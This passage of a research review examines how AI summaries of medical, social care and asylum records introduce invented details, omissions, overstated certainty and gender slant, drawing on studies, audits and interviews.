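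Before the San Francisco study, the hospital used software to remove identifying details from the notes, and the software sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 had instructions not to add anything that was missing from the note, but it filled in redacted text 15 times. This was the most common type of hallucination in the study. In one summary it wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the real diagnosis was migraine.

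GPT-4 also invented specialist appointments and advice about when to come back, much of it medically sensible. Excluding these errors and the cases where it filled in redacted text raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. This adjustment is reasonable for a hospital that summarises unredacted notes, but less so for files that pass between agencies, because passages about other people may be blacked out.

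A senior emergency physician scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 means potential for death. The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more, including the invented stroke, which scored 6. The scale covers injury and distress to the patient, so it is a poor guide to other harms a summary can cause. The omissions included a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose and a report of a suspicious injury, either of which might be the most important line in the note for a psychiatrist or a child protection worker.

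When Asgari and colleagues changed the prompt between two of their set-ups, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. Both prompts told GPT-4 to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript had no information. The second prompt also let it leave out empty sections and mark a problem's status as "unknown". This comparison comes close to testing the effect of compulsory headings, but the prompts differed in several other ways, and the fall in hallucinations could be due to chance.

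### Personal and uncertain material

Lizarazo Jimenez and colleagues ran the study closest to personal histories, judging summaries partly on what patients had said about their lives. Clinicians wrote a reference summary of each of the 72 consultations, following guidance to include daily routines, sources of support, stressful events, preferences about care and whatever gave the person's life meaning. The guidance was based on interviews with patients and clinicians. Two reviewers then compared these summaries with those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 and the best of the five, without being told which was which. Scores ran from −5, strongly favouring the clinicians' version, to +5, strongly favouring the model's.

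| Quality | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Patient-centredness | −4.0 |
| Correctness | −2.5 |
| Completeness | −0.6 |
| Fluency | −0.6 |
| Conciseness | +0.6 |

The consultations touched on an average of 3.6 areas of personal life, while the model's summaries touched on 0.8. Nearly half the summaries (35 of 72) had no personal content, although only one consultation lacked it. The completeness score barely reflects this loss, so a clinic that tested only for completeness could have concluded that the model almost matched its staff.

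For correctness, reviewers gave −3 for one invented detail and −5 for more than two. The average of −2.5 means that inventions were common, but it can't be converted into a rate. The researchers mention invented procedures and medications but no invented life events. In this study, then, the main risk to a patient's account of her own life was that the summary would leave it out.

All five models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers chose them because the recordings could not leave the institution. Larger models may well do better, but a clinic or council with similar rules would face a similar choice. The researchers suggest that the models missed personal content because biomedical text dominates their training data. That explanation is uncertain, since they also state that none of the five was trained on clinical summaries from health records.

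Commercial scribes have a related weakness, and Draper and colleagues advise clinicians to check particularly for missing psychosocial details. The number of errors also varied with the conversation. The median was zero in the headache consultation, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and five in the rash consultation, where the diagnosis was uncertain and the patient needed more tests. Eight scenarios are too few to establish that uncertainty caused the difference, and the researchers also point to tangled speech, such as a patient who answered "no, no, no, no, yes". Still, uncertain diagnoses and tangled answers are common in therapy and social work.

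### How people do on the same task

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven GPs wrote 70 fictional primary care records, each with ten entries covering at least two years. Between November 2023 and January 2024, a different GP and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three more GPs rated each pair and, in their comments, reported 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The raters slightly preferred the clinicians' summaries overall (7.39 vs 7.00 out of 10), but thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important.

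Three limitations weaken the near-tie as evidence. Raters were not told who had written a summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. The error counts come from the raters' comments rather than a check of every claim, so both counts may be too low. One doctor wrote all ten entries in each record, so the summarisers did not have to deal with the contradictions and missing letters of a real file.

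Only one of the 11 AI errors was labelled a hallucination. GPT-4 correctly reported that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug, but it invented the reason, "due to worsening control". The record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. A similar mistake in a social work file could misstate why a parent moved house or missed a meeting.

On real records, clinicians have done somewhat better. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Blinded reviewers scored both versions about equally for correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. They rejected nine of the AI summaries outright. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, reported average correctness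 scores of 4.90 out of 5 for physicians' notes and 4.52 for the model's.

*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, used four consultations staged with actors to compare notes from four unnamed commercial AI scribes with notes by the GPs who ran the consultations. Three other GPs watched the videos and rated all 20 notes. The doctors' notes had the lowest average score, 38 out of 50 against 40 to 45 for the scribes, though the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors' notes also ranked second-lowest for freedom from hallucination.

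The doctors had written down things they had not said aloud. One GP told a patient "let's get some blood tests done", then listed a liver function test in the note. Another note recorded a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit, which nobody had mentioned. The study counted these as hallucinations because its definition required everything in the note to be verifiable from the transcript. It would therefore give the same score to a doctor who recorded her own decision to order a liver function test and a scribe that guessed the test from the same conversation.

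Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used an LLM judge to split physicians' discharge summaries of 200 American hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and look for each in the earlier notes. The judge found support for only 18.8%. The share was 65.4% for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from 2024, and 63.5% for those by Med42, a medical model.

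The physicians did not necessarily make up the unsupported four fifths of what they wrote. Dua and colleagues stress that an unsupported fact may come from a decision made on the day of discharge, a talk with the patient or the doctor's own reading of the case. The models had only the notes, so their unsupported third is harder to justify. That third is still not a hallucination rate, because the judge accepted only direct support and rejected plausible inferences.

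Training models to imitate summaries written by clinicians may teach them to add unsupported material. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B made 57 hallucinations after further training on such summaries, nearly twice as many as before. GPT-5, a 2025 model without that training, made 36 on the same test. A likely reason is that doctors include details that aren't in the notes because they have met the patient, and Llama learned to add such details without having done so.

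### Letters with every fact supplied

Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, report no hallucinations in 135 prior-authorisation letters, which ask American insurers to approve a treatment. The researchers wrote 45 fictional cases, nine of them psychiatric, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a letter for every case. The prompt gave the diagnosis, the treatment requested and the full history, including the dose, length and outcome of every earlier treatment. They confirmed no invented drugs, trials, clinical values or insurer policies, and no wrong diagnostic codes.

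The result fits the idea that models invent less when the prompt supplies all the details they need, but Awan and Raza compared only five letters with their cases line by line. Even if 45% of all the letters had contained an error, five chosen at random would all have been error-free about one time in twenty. Their definition of hallucination was also narrow. Claude and Gemini put billing codes for procedures or drugs in 45 of their 90 letters, although the prompt had not supplied such codes. Awan and Raza treated the codes as useful content and did not check them as part of the hallucination test.

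Awan and Raza expect more errors with incomplete records. Their letters can't be compared directly with the San Francisco summaries, because the models were newer and the task was different. To test this directly, researchers could give the same model the same 45 cases with some facts removed.

### Counts from newer models

Most of these counts come from models that have since been replaced. Asgari et al., Williams et al. and Shemtob et al. all tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025. No published count appears to cover summaries of personal files by a model released in 2026.

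The nearest error counts come from a test in which models answered questions in conversations about stroke care rather than summarising records. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no hallucinations in June 2026. This was a clear improvement on October 2025, when GPT-5 produced two on the same benchmark and OpenAI's o3 produced nine.

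The 2023 figures are therefore probably too high for today's best models on a clear, complete consultation. It is unknown whether they are also too high for a patchy file.

### Whether an inference counts as an error

Clinicians who read the same summary often disagree about what is hallucinated. In *CARE* (2026), which tested three collections of medical text, pairs of clinicians marked sentences as hallucinated or not. Their agreement on the hallucinated ones ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, where 1 means they marked exactly the same sentences. The three raters in the Australian study also agreed poorly on how free of hallucination the summaries were.

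Simple percentages can hide such disagreement. Williams and colleagues report that their reviewers initially agreed on 93.6% of hallucination judgements. But when errors are rare, reviewers can easily agree on most sentences because most contain no errors. If two reviewers each flag three of 100 sentences, with no overlap, they still agree on the other 94.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* attributes much of the problem to the rule that reviewers apply. Its measured hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when its LLM judge could accept inferences. Under this looser rule, the judge passes a claim if the facts from the consultation contain a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase of it. A claim without such a match passes only if the judge considers it a reasonable inference or a standard clinical phrase. The judge must still reject a drug dose with no basis, a test nobody mentioned, a diagnosis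 that is neither stated nor inferable, and anything that contradicts the conversation.

The literal rule produced false alarms. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because nobody had said "emesis", the medical word for vomiting. Counting these as inventions makes the measure unreliable for comparing products.

The sample note in the paper's appendix shows how much a lenient rule for accepting inferences can let through. A man describes burning stomach pain, and his doctor orders tests without naming a disease. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", without "likely" or "possible". The note also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript. It turns about fifteen years of smoking into "15 pack-year", which implies a pack a day, and his remark about his father's stomach problems and ulcers into a "significant"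 family history of peptic ulcer disease. The paper's list of acceptable inferences includes "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), but it also accepts the diagnosis without "likely".

In that case the doctor has ordered tests and will see the man again in four weeks, so a premature diagnosis has a fair chance of being corrected. The fictional woman's record ends with "?PTSD, refer". Applying the two rules by hand to four possible summaries of that entry gives these verdicts.

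| Summary of "?PTSD, refer" | Literal rule | Rule that accepts inference | Faithful to the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A nurse queried post-traumatic stress disorder" | Might reject, since the entry has only a question mark and an abbreviation | Accepts | Yes |
| "Suspected PTSD" | Might reject | Accepts | Yes, with a date and source |
| "Likely PTSD" | Rejects | Probably accepts | No |
| "PTSD" | Should reject, but the word does appear | Probably accepts | No |

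The accepting rule fails on the last line because of the order of its steps. The judge first looks for a direct mention and finds "PTSD" in entry 4, so the claim can pass before the judge considers how sure the nurse was. Even if the judge went on to the next step, PTSD might well look like a reasonable inference from a bereavement, a difficult childhood and a nurse's suspicion. None of the compulsory grounds for rejection clearly applies, because the entry names the diagnosis, if only as a question, and nothing in the record contradicts it.

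The argument for accepting inference therefore justifies changes in wording but not in certainty. A summary can infer from the entry that the nurse suspected PTSD, but not that the woman has it. A better rule would let a summary reword an entry without changing how certain it is, when it applied or who said it. Under that rule, a summary could say "queried post-traumatic stress disorder" but not "PTSD". The stomach patient's note would pass only if it described the ulcer as likely.

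None of the studies in which people checked AI summaries had a separate category for uncertain statements rewritten as certain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* did count this error, which it called "hardened uncertainty", but in notes written by clinicians. Reviewers of AI summaries had to label a suspected diagnosis stated as fact either a hallucination or supported, and they may not all have chosen the same label. A summariser could therefore score well on every count of hallucinations and still regularly turn suspected diagnoses into definite ones.

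## Experiments on overstated and slanted summaries

Several experiments have looked for summaries that invent nothing but make the source's claims broader, more certain or more one-sided. Some used scientific papers rather than records about people, so only some of their findings apply to life histories.

### Overgeneralised research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, from the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to the newest, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised the abstracts of 200 papers in leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies. Researchers recorded whether each original and each summary contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion.

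- **Generics** make a claim about a whole category without indicating how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A narrower version would describe the families in the study.
- **Present-tense conclusions** extend a result beyond the people tested. One paper reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
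- **Recommendations** turn a finding into advice. One paper described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original text did not. In one case, an abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

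Six of the models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts under three different instructions. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
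| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The other four models received only the plain request. Claude 2 produced 19 summaries with broad conclusions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40, ChatGPT-4.5 41 and LLaMA 2 51. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. That holds within the LLaMA and Claude families, although none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original texts. ChatGPT-4.5, however, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The opposite error, narrowing a broad conclusion, was rare. With the plain request, the six newer models made this error in 2–5% of summaries and overgeneralised in 14–71%.

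Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90%. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when they try not to, but they haven't tested the idea. The instruction to "avoid inaccuracies" also leaves out tense and scope, and a broad claim that sounds true may not look like an inaccuracy. This could explain why the instruction didn't reduce broad conclusions, but not why it increased them.

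Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new medical studies for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as in the experts' summaries. Odds make such differences look large when the outcome is common. For example, a rise from 20% to 89% multiplies the odds by 32 but the share by only 4.5. The comparison also left out the Claude family, which did best on abstracts, and writers in a university press office might have done worse than the experts.

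The method counts changes in wording, some of them harmless. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek changed a statement that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which many readers would not notice. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so their rates do not measure how often a summary would mislead someone.

No one appears to have repeated this test on newer models. In the nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated one-sentence research conclusions. Both models rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower than laypeople did. Asked how best to report a moderately sized treatment effect, ChatGPT-5 chose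 the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek in 56% of its answers. ChatGPT-5 chose from four ready-made sentences, so it may behave differently when it writes a summary.

### From research findings to a person's history

Of the errors in these experiments, the change from past to present tense carries over best to personal histories. A model can turn "had low mood" into "has low mood" just as it turns "did not increase" into "does not increase", but the error is worse in a personal history. A 2014 finding about coffee may well still hold, so the present tense only broadens the claim. The invented woman's low mood after her bereavement lifted within two months, so it is false to say that she "has low mood".

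Turning one episode into a trait resembles turning a study's result into a generic claim. "She drinks" leaves out how often, just as "children like sweets" leaves out how many children do. But Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions about groups of people or things, whereas a case file concerns one person. A model that overgeneralises from a sample to a population may not do the same from one evening to a person's whole life, so their percentages can't serve as estimates for personal histories.

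Recommendations are harder to classify. If a summary of "?PTSD, refer" advised trauma therapy, it would go beyond the nurse's entry, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet went beyond the diet study. But many professional reports are supposed to end with advice, so whether an added recommendation is an error depends on what the reader asked for.

The 2025 experiment did not really test whether models present allegations as facts. It used abstracts, in which scientists vouch for their own results, whereas the triage nurse wrote down the partner's remark without vouching for it. ChatGPT-5 often chose a sentence without "This study suggests", which is slightly relevant because those words show where the claim comes from. But a multiple-choice question about a treatment is weak evidence of how a model would handle an accusation. A proper test would give models files in which the same remark comes from a partner,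 a police officer or the person herself, and count how often the summary names the speaker.

Whether a query becomes a diagnosis is a question that researchers have tested on clinical text.

### Doubts that disappear from clinical text

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, used software to find 9,184 statements with a marker of certainty in 1,200 passages and reports from hospital records. The markers ranged from "no evidence of" through "likely", "possible" and "unclear" to signs that a condition was only under investigation, including the clinical question mark. Three models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, then summarised each document twice for another clinician, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to add nothing and keep uncertain statements uncertain.

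| Outcome (range across the three models) | Plain instruction | Told to keep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Condition appeared in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of these, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Of these, stated as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% |

Only about 2% of the conditions that appeared became less certain. When the models rewrote the documents for patients, who are least able to spot the change, they made 43–45% of the conditions definite. The models could often recognise the markers. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash individual statements and asked how certain each one was, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time. A common automatic measure of text similarity gave scores of around 82% in all experimental conditions, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the problem.

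The figure of roughly 40% is probably too high an estimate of lost doubt. About 35% of the statements were plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which expressed no doubt in the first place. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the statements and found the software had extracted 82% correctly. Software that searches for listed phrases can also miss unusual wording, so it might count a summary as definite when the summary expressed doubt in phrases not on the list.

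Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared the certainty of sentences using an LLM judge instead of a list of phrases. The judge read a sentence and a model's rewrite of it, without labels, and picked the one that sounded more certain. On 240 pairs, it matched the average verdict of human raters better than a typical individual rater did, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

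The newest models in this study still overstated certainty. When paraphrasing single sentences from radiology reports, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17.4% of sentences and lowered it in 10.0%. GPT-5.4 raised it in 16.2% and lowered it in 2.8%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 15.5% and lowered it in 3.1%. Changes in certainty were far more common when models rewrote scientific findings as news. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may have been trained on similar scientific claims and fall back on familiar wording, whereas it has no earlier information about a particular patient. This explanation is mildly encouraging for personal histories, but they did not test it.

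When models rewrote the findings sections of whole radiology reports, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. Part of the drop from the single-sentence rate may be because half of the single sentences were chosen for containing words such as "suggests", while a whole report also has many plain statements. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated the whole-report version of their judge against human raters.

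Small rates of overstatement can also build up when text is rewritten repeatedly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences and then kept paraphrasing its own output, the share of sentences more certain than the original grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. A care record can go through a similar chain, from consultation note to referral letter to assessment, with a different tool at each step.

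Instructions help more when they identify the specific problem. Telling models to preserve the original level of certainty, along with two more general warnings, cut the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases, which the general warnings alone had not done. The instruction that Du and colleagues used had a similar partial effect. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) examined 4,500 patient summaries and found that models also worded uncertain observations more cautiously when given retrieved explanatory material and explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty. A social work department that writes its own prompts would therefore do better to ask models to keep words such as "suspected" than to ask for accuracy.

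Advice conflicts on how to set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the low setting. Belem and colleagues found 9–20% more distortion at 0, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies used different models and measured different changes, so neither settles which temperature to use for summarising case files.

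In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the view that AI summaries often turn possibilities into facts. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had one model insert a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an open possibility. Other models then summarised the hospital stay. The main model tested, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Gemma nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility. It stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of summaries, or less than 4% of those that repeated it.

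This is hard to reconcile with the 38–42% that Du and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues used mostly newer models, and the doubts they inserted were explicit, whereas real notes often contain only a question mark or an abbreviation. They also used an LLM judge, which can recognise doubt in unfamiliar wording. Recent models therefore seem fairly likely to preserve a "possible" written out in a full sentence, but it is less clear whether they preserve the doubt in "?PTSD". All these tests used hospital or scientific text, and none used therapy notes, social work files or interview transcripts.

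Summaries that kept the doubt were still unsafe, because no one had reason to suspect that the patients had the inserted diagnoses. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the insertions to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard quality scores did not change detectably. If an AI scribe had written the invented woman's "?PTSD" when no nurse suspected PTSD, a later summary could keep the question mark and still lead to a course of assessments.

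### The same care record with the gender changed

A summary can also mislead through what it mentions and how bluntly it is worded. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this at the London School of Economics using social care records in which social workers in a London borough had briefly described the needs of 617 older people. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a copy of each description that changed only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". He discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. He also excluded texts about domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the gender would not describe a comparable situation.

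Four small models that run on an ordinary graphics card then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, giving 29,616 summaries. Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, from the same year, showed the most. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some. These are extracts from Gemma's summaries of matching records:

| Man | Woman |
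|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing his needs. The average gap was modest, with about 4% fewer words for physical health problems and 8% fewer for mental health problems in Gemma's summaries of women. Chance can explain a difference within any single pair of summaries, because the models would produce a different summary each time, even from the same text. The evidence for bias is the difference in the totals, which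 also appeared in a separate set of about 400 artificial records.

The older models tended to include different facts for men and women. BART ended one woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence missing from the man's version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant, but Rickman notes that a single such remark could affect how a care worker treats someone. In another pair, T5 described a man as reluctant to accept a cream for a rash and a woman as "verbally and physically abusive".

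Very little of this came from models inventing facts. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added one that wasn't in the record. "Health complications" is a vague but fair description of delirium and a chest infection, so a reviewer who checked each claim against the woman's record would probably pass it. To see the slant, the reviewer would have to compare her summary with that of a man whose record was otherwise identical.

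Councils allocate care according to need, and Rickman argues that playing down women's needs could mean they receive less care. He did not test this by asking social workers to make decisions from the summaries. The records were only 200–500 words long. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma also suggests that a result for one model is a poor guide to another. A council would need to run the comparison on the model it intends to use, and could extend it to ethnicity or other characteristics.

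### Psychologists' ratings of AI reports

Psychological reports combine a summary of a person's difficulties with advice on what to do about them. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues (2025) asked 249 licensed American psychologists to rate reports written by GPT-4 and by humans. The reports were based on made-up assessment data for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), intellectual disability, depression and anxiety. The psychologists preferred the human reports for writing style, organisation and overall quality, but their ratings of readability did not differ significantly.

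NovoPsych's *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?* gives more detailed figures from the study. NovoPsych sells its own AI report-writing tool, so it has an interest in how people read the results. Each psychologist rated one report of each kind without knowing who wrote them.

| Outcome | GPT-4 | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary rated average or better | 52% | 65% |
| Recommendations rated average or better | 73% | 55% |
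| Rater comfortable signing the report | 43.1% | 49.6% |
| Average time to write it | 91.5 seconds | 2.5 hours |

The researchers used GPT-4 in November 2023, and later models may well write better summaries. They also left its reports unedited, which is unusual in practice. *AI in Psychoeducational Assessment* surveyed 100 school psychologists who used AI at work, including 45 who used it to write reports. None of the 45 relied on it for a whole report, and nearly all edited what it produced. Two thirds used it to generate recommendations, the part that Lockwood and colleagues' raters liked best.

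None of these ratings measures accuracy. The psychologists scored qualities such as style and organisation without checking each claim against the test data, so a low score for a summary might reflect dull writing, poor synthesis or a factual error. High scores for recommendations are just as ambiguous, because specific, confident advice is useful when the child's results support it but could also be rated highly when it goes further than they justify.

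## Audits, interviews and case reports from clinics, social work and asylum casework

Auditors, interviewers and journalists have found the same kinds of errors in products that clinics, councils and the Home Office now use. Their evidence is closer to everyday practice than most of the experiments, but little of it includes an error rate. A false entry was usually discovered because a patient happened to read a letter or a social worker remembered the conversation, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

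### Clinical notes

Ontario, Canada, has a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, therapists and other health professionals can buy. To choose them, the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each bidder returned the notes its product generated, and medical evaluators judged whether they were accurate and complete. The results appear in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

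All 20 approved products made mistakes. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes stated that the patient had anxiety or that there were "no masses found", though neither subject had come up in the recording. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patients' mental health problems in at least one of their two notes. Six of these apparently did so in both, which would mean that 23 of the 40 notes had such omissions.

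These counts don't show how often scribes make mistakes, because a product with one invented detail counts the same as a product with ten. Two recordings are also too few to rank the products. The results may make the products look better than they are, because the companies produced the notes without supervision. They signed statements that they had not edited anything, but the Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that they could have run each recording several times or altered the results.

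The tests are fairly old too. The auditor published them in May 2026 without saying when they were done, but the list of approved products came into use in April 2025, so they probably took place that spring at the latest. Doctors who use scribes describe rapid improvement. Sean Stevens, a GP in Perth who also advises a scribe company, told Australia's ABC News in August 2026 that three years earlier he had to correct several things in every transcript, and that he now makes about one correction in every three or four transcripts. For a GP who sees 25 patients a day, that would still be six to eight corrections daily, and Stevens's figure covers only the errors he notices.

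Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose in testing and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Futurism's *Tell Me, Doc*. That is correct but not very reassuring, since real consultations are seldom easier to transcribe than prepared recordings. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, said that about 5,000 doctors in the province were using AI scribes, and that she had asked her own doctor to check the transcript of her visit.

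Accuracy counted for very little in the decision to approve a product. Bidders could earn up to 530 points, of which 159 were for a presence in Ontario and 20 were for accurate notes. They needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any one criterion. A product that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still earn up to 437 points. The 20 approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

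The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the first proposal, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave accuracy, security and bias enough weight. It accepted minimum scores for future purchases, but gave only security and privacy as reasons.

Ontario also relies on doctors to catch errors the test missed. OntarioMD, a health body that helped to run the purchase, has issued guidelines on reviewing the notes by hand, but doctors do not have to confirm in the software that they have done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future products could require this. A confirmation button would make it clear who was responsible for a note, but would not show that anyone had compared it with the conversation.

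The auditor cited England as a better example because NHS England told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The guidance does not seem to have solved the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found errors in drug names and diagnoses. She also reported that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device.

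### Social work records

The Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study of social work gives the best account of how staff deal with such errors. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. The interviews covered work with both adults and children.

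In one case, an AI tool reported suicidal thoughts that the client had never voiced. CARE (2026), a campaign group that quotes the study, writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. A social worker who spots such a warning in a draft can delete it in a few seconds. Once it is on file, a colleague who did not hear the conversation can't safely ignore it, because ignoring a real warning could lead to a death. Invented risks may therefore be harder to remove from a record than other invented details.

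The social workers nonetheless welcomed the tools, and many reported that they saved time, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker argues that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care. The tools could also make records more accurate, because a social worker who isn't taking notes can listen more closely, and notes written from memory at the end of the day have their own gaps and mistakes. But the researchers did not compare AI notes with notes social workers wrote themselves, so the interviews don't show whether the records got better or worse.

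The people interviewed accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote. They disagreed about how accurate the tools were and what human review should involve, according to an extract from Parker's institute. A reviewed summary may therefore have been checked line by line at one council and only read quickly for anything odd at another. The institute called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

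Interviews like these are good for finding out what kinds of error occur and how staff respond, but 39 people's recollections can't show how common the errors are. The interviewees were all staff, too. A social worker would probably notice if a summary mentioned suicide when the client had not, but only the client might notice that it had made an old quarrel with her sister sound like a permanent break.

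### Asylum interviews

In an asylum interview, a person describes what they fled, often in great detail and through an interpreter. The caseworker who decides the claim judges whether the account is believable, and inconsistencies count against it. If a summary changes a date or leaves out a threat, a truthful claimant can appear to contradict themselves.

The Home Office tested its summarisation tool in two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it each time. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Caseworkers with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office describes this as a 32% saving, which implies they took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

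A spot check found decisions of similar quality in both groups, and none of the reasons for marking a decision down related to the tool. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is only partly reassuring because people often can't tell what has influenced them. The Home Office warned that the pilot was small, that it relied on caseworkers' own records of their time, and that the units taking part were not representative.

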